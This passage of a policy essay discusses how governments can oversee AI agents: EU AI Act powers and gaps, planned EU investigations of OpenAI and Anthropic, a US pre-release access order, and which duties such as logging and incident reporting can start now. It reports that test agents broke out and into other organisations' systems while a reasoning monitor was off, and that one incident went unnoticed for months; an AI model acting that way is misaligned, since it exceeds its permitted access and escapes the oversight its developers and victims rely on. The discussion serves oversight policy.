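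But the government still has to know whether the licensed firms are doing their job. An AI company has a reason to choose the most lenient firm, and officials would struggle to notice that leniency without a reliable measure of biological risk. Hadfield acknowledges that there is no established science for evaluating the risks of a particular AI system. The idea therefore seems better suited to harms that officials can count. One of Hadfield's examples is a requirement that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, which a government could check from accident reports.

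### What the EU can already do

The EU gave its regulator, the European Commission, legal powers before anyone had settled how to evaluate agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request changes. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

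The European Commission is now working on the measurements themselves. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 experts whose work includes evaluation methods. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be, and the Commission's *Call for participants* asks for advice on embedded evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office presented its own review of AI abilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory body. The Commission may prove a slow or poor evaluator, but without the Act it would have had much less reason to do this work.

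The Act fits AI models better than the agents that run on them. Gardhouse and Oueslati find gaps in five areas, each with a different remedy.

| Area | The gap | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The Act asks for accuracy, but many agent tasks have no single correct answer | Better measurement |
| Misuse | Only model developers must address misuse, while companies that build agents have just general cybersecurity duties | A change in who is responsible |
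| Privacy | The rules assume a fixed set of data collected before release, but agents keep collecting it | New rules for data gathered during use |
| Equity | Impact assessments leave out many important uses, including private employers' systems, and happen only periodically | Wider scope and continuous checks |
| Oversight | The "stop button" rule assumes that someone can safely halt an agent | Engineering and automatic monitoring |

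The case for doing the science before regulating is clearest for performance. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance and has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud. A regulator can't check whether such an agent is 95% accurate until someone defines a correct allocation. Lawmakers can address the misuse gap without such research, because they already know about prompt injection and could make the company that builds an agent responsible for defending against it.

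The technical standards for high-risk systems could close some of these gaps, but they were running late when Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote in May 2026, and the standards body expected to finish them late that year. The state of the science may explain part of the delay, but whether a private employer's hiring agent needs an impact assessment is a political choice.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

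The first important test of these powers concerns the break-ins of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

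On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has officially said only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

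The main legal dispute so far is whether the Act applies to companies that were testing AI agents when the agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. Better evaluations wouldn't resolve this dispute, because everyone agrees that the break-ins happened.

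Measurement would matter more at the next stage, when the Commission would decide whether OpenAI assessed its risks adequately. To do that, it needs some idea of what a competent developer would have found in advance. OpenAI could say that nobody had an established way to predict that its agents would get out. But the Commission could also rely on the facts that OpenAI had an alert on June 27, its staff let the test continue, and the monitor of the models' reasoning wasn't running during the break-in. An investigator can judge those decisions without knowing the upper limit of the model's abilities.

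Enforcement is also slow. If the investigations open in December, they will start about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. If the best agents' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have grown about 2.6-fold by then. A fine may make companies more careful with the next model, but an investigation this slow can't control the model that caused the incident.

### Thirty days of access in the US

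In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order says that it creates no licensing requirement.

Thirty days of access is enough for METR's usual one-to-two-week procedure, with at least two weeks left to act on the result. It is too short for a six-week test and far too short to build a new test suite, so the government would need to have its tests ready before access began. Access before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company, as the case of OpenAI's research model showed.

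The government has gone beyond voluntary access. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A government can evidently stop a model without waiting for the science of evaluation to mature. It is harder to judge whether it stops the right ones. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If the methods stay secret, outside researchers can't find mistakes in them or use them to build better tests.

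An earlier order by President Biden required developers to share the results of certain red-team tests. Hadfield notes that it didn't specify how to conduct them. That left room for better methods, but President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and a rule that lasts only 15 months can't produce much evidence.

### Which duties can start now?

Only some regulatory duties depend on measurement. Weak measurement is a serious problem for a law that requires proof of safety, but much less of one for a law that requires companies to keep records.

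| Duty | What someone has to measure | Can it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Register a model or agent | Nothing | Yes |
| Keep logs of an agent's actions | Nothing, though someone must choose what to record | Yes |
| Give outside testers access | Nothing | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Whether an incident happened | Yes, for incidents that someone notices |
| Restrict a model that shows a dangerous ability | A lower bound on its ability | Yes, where a suitable test exists |
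| Justify the assumptions behind a test | How likely the assumptions are to be true | Partly |
| Release only agents proven safe | An upper bound on ability, and behaviour in use | No |

Logging should come early because later measurements depend on it. Anthropic could search 141,006 old runs for break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts. Tabassi and colleagues would like logs to include the alternatives an agent considered and why it rejected them. They say researchers still need to work out how to present this without overwhelming reviewers, but a company can record every tool call, its result and who approved it without waiting for that research.

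Incident reports are hard to interpret because their number depends on how well a company monitors its agents, as well as on how many incidents occur. Suppose a company has 20 serious incidents a year and its monitors catch half of them, so it reports 10. If it improves its monitors until they catch 90%, it reports 18 and appears almost twice as dangerous, although nothing else has changed. A regulator that punished companies for the number of reports would discourage them from looking for incidents. It would learn more by studying each incident and asking how long the company took to notice it.

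A reporting deadline also does little if it begins only when the company learns of the incident. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from January to August. The law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, and someone would have to check the monitor's coverage and detection rate. A regulator could use logs to check the first and staged attacks to estimate the second.

Outside testers need money as well as a legal right of access. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can support independent evaluators, but the amounts need not be large. Assessing five companies twice a year, the way METR assessed Anthropic, would take six people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or $480,000 per company. A law could make the companies pay this into a common fund, so that no tester depended on the company it was assessing. It could also let a regulator who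 had seen the full report, rather than the company, decide which findings the public may read.
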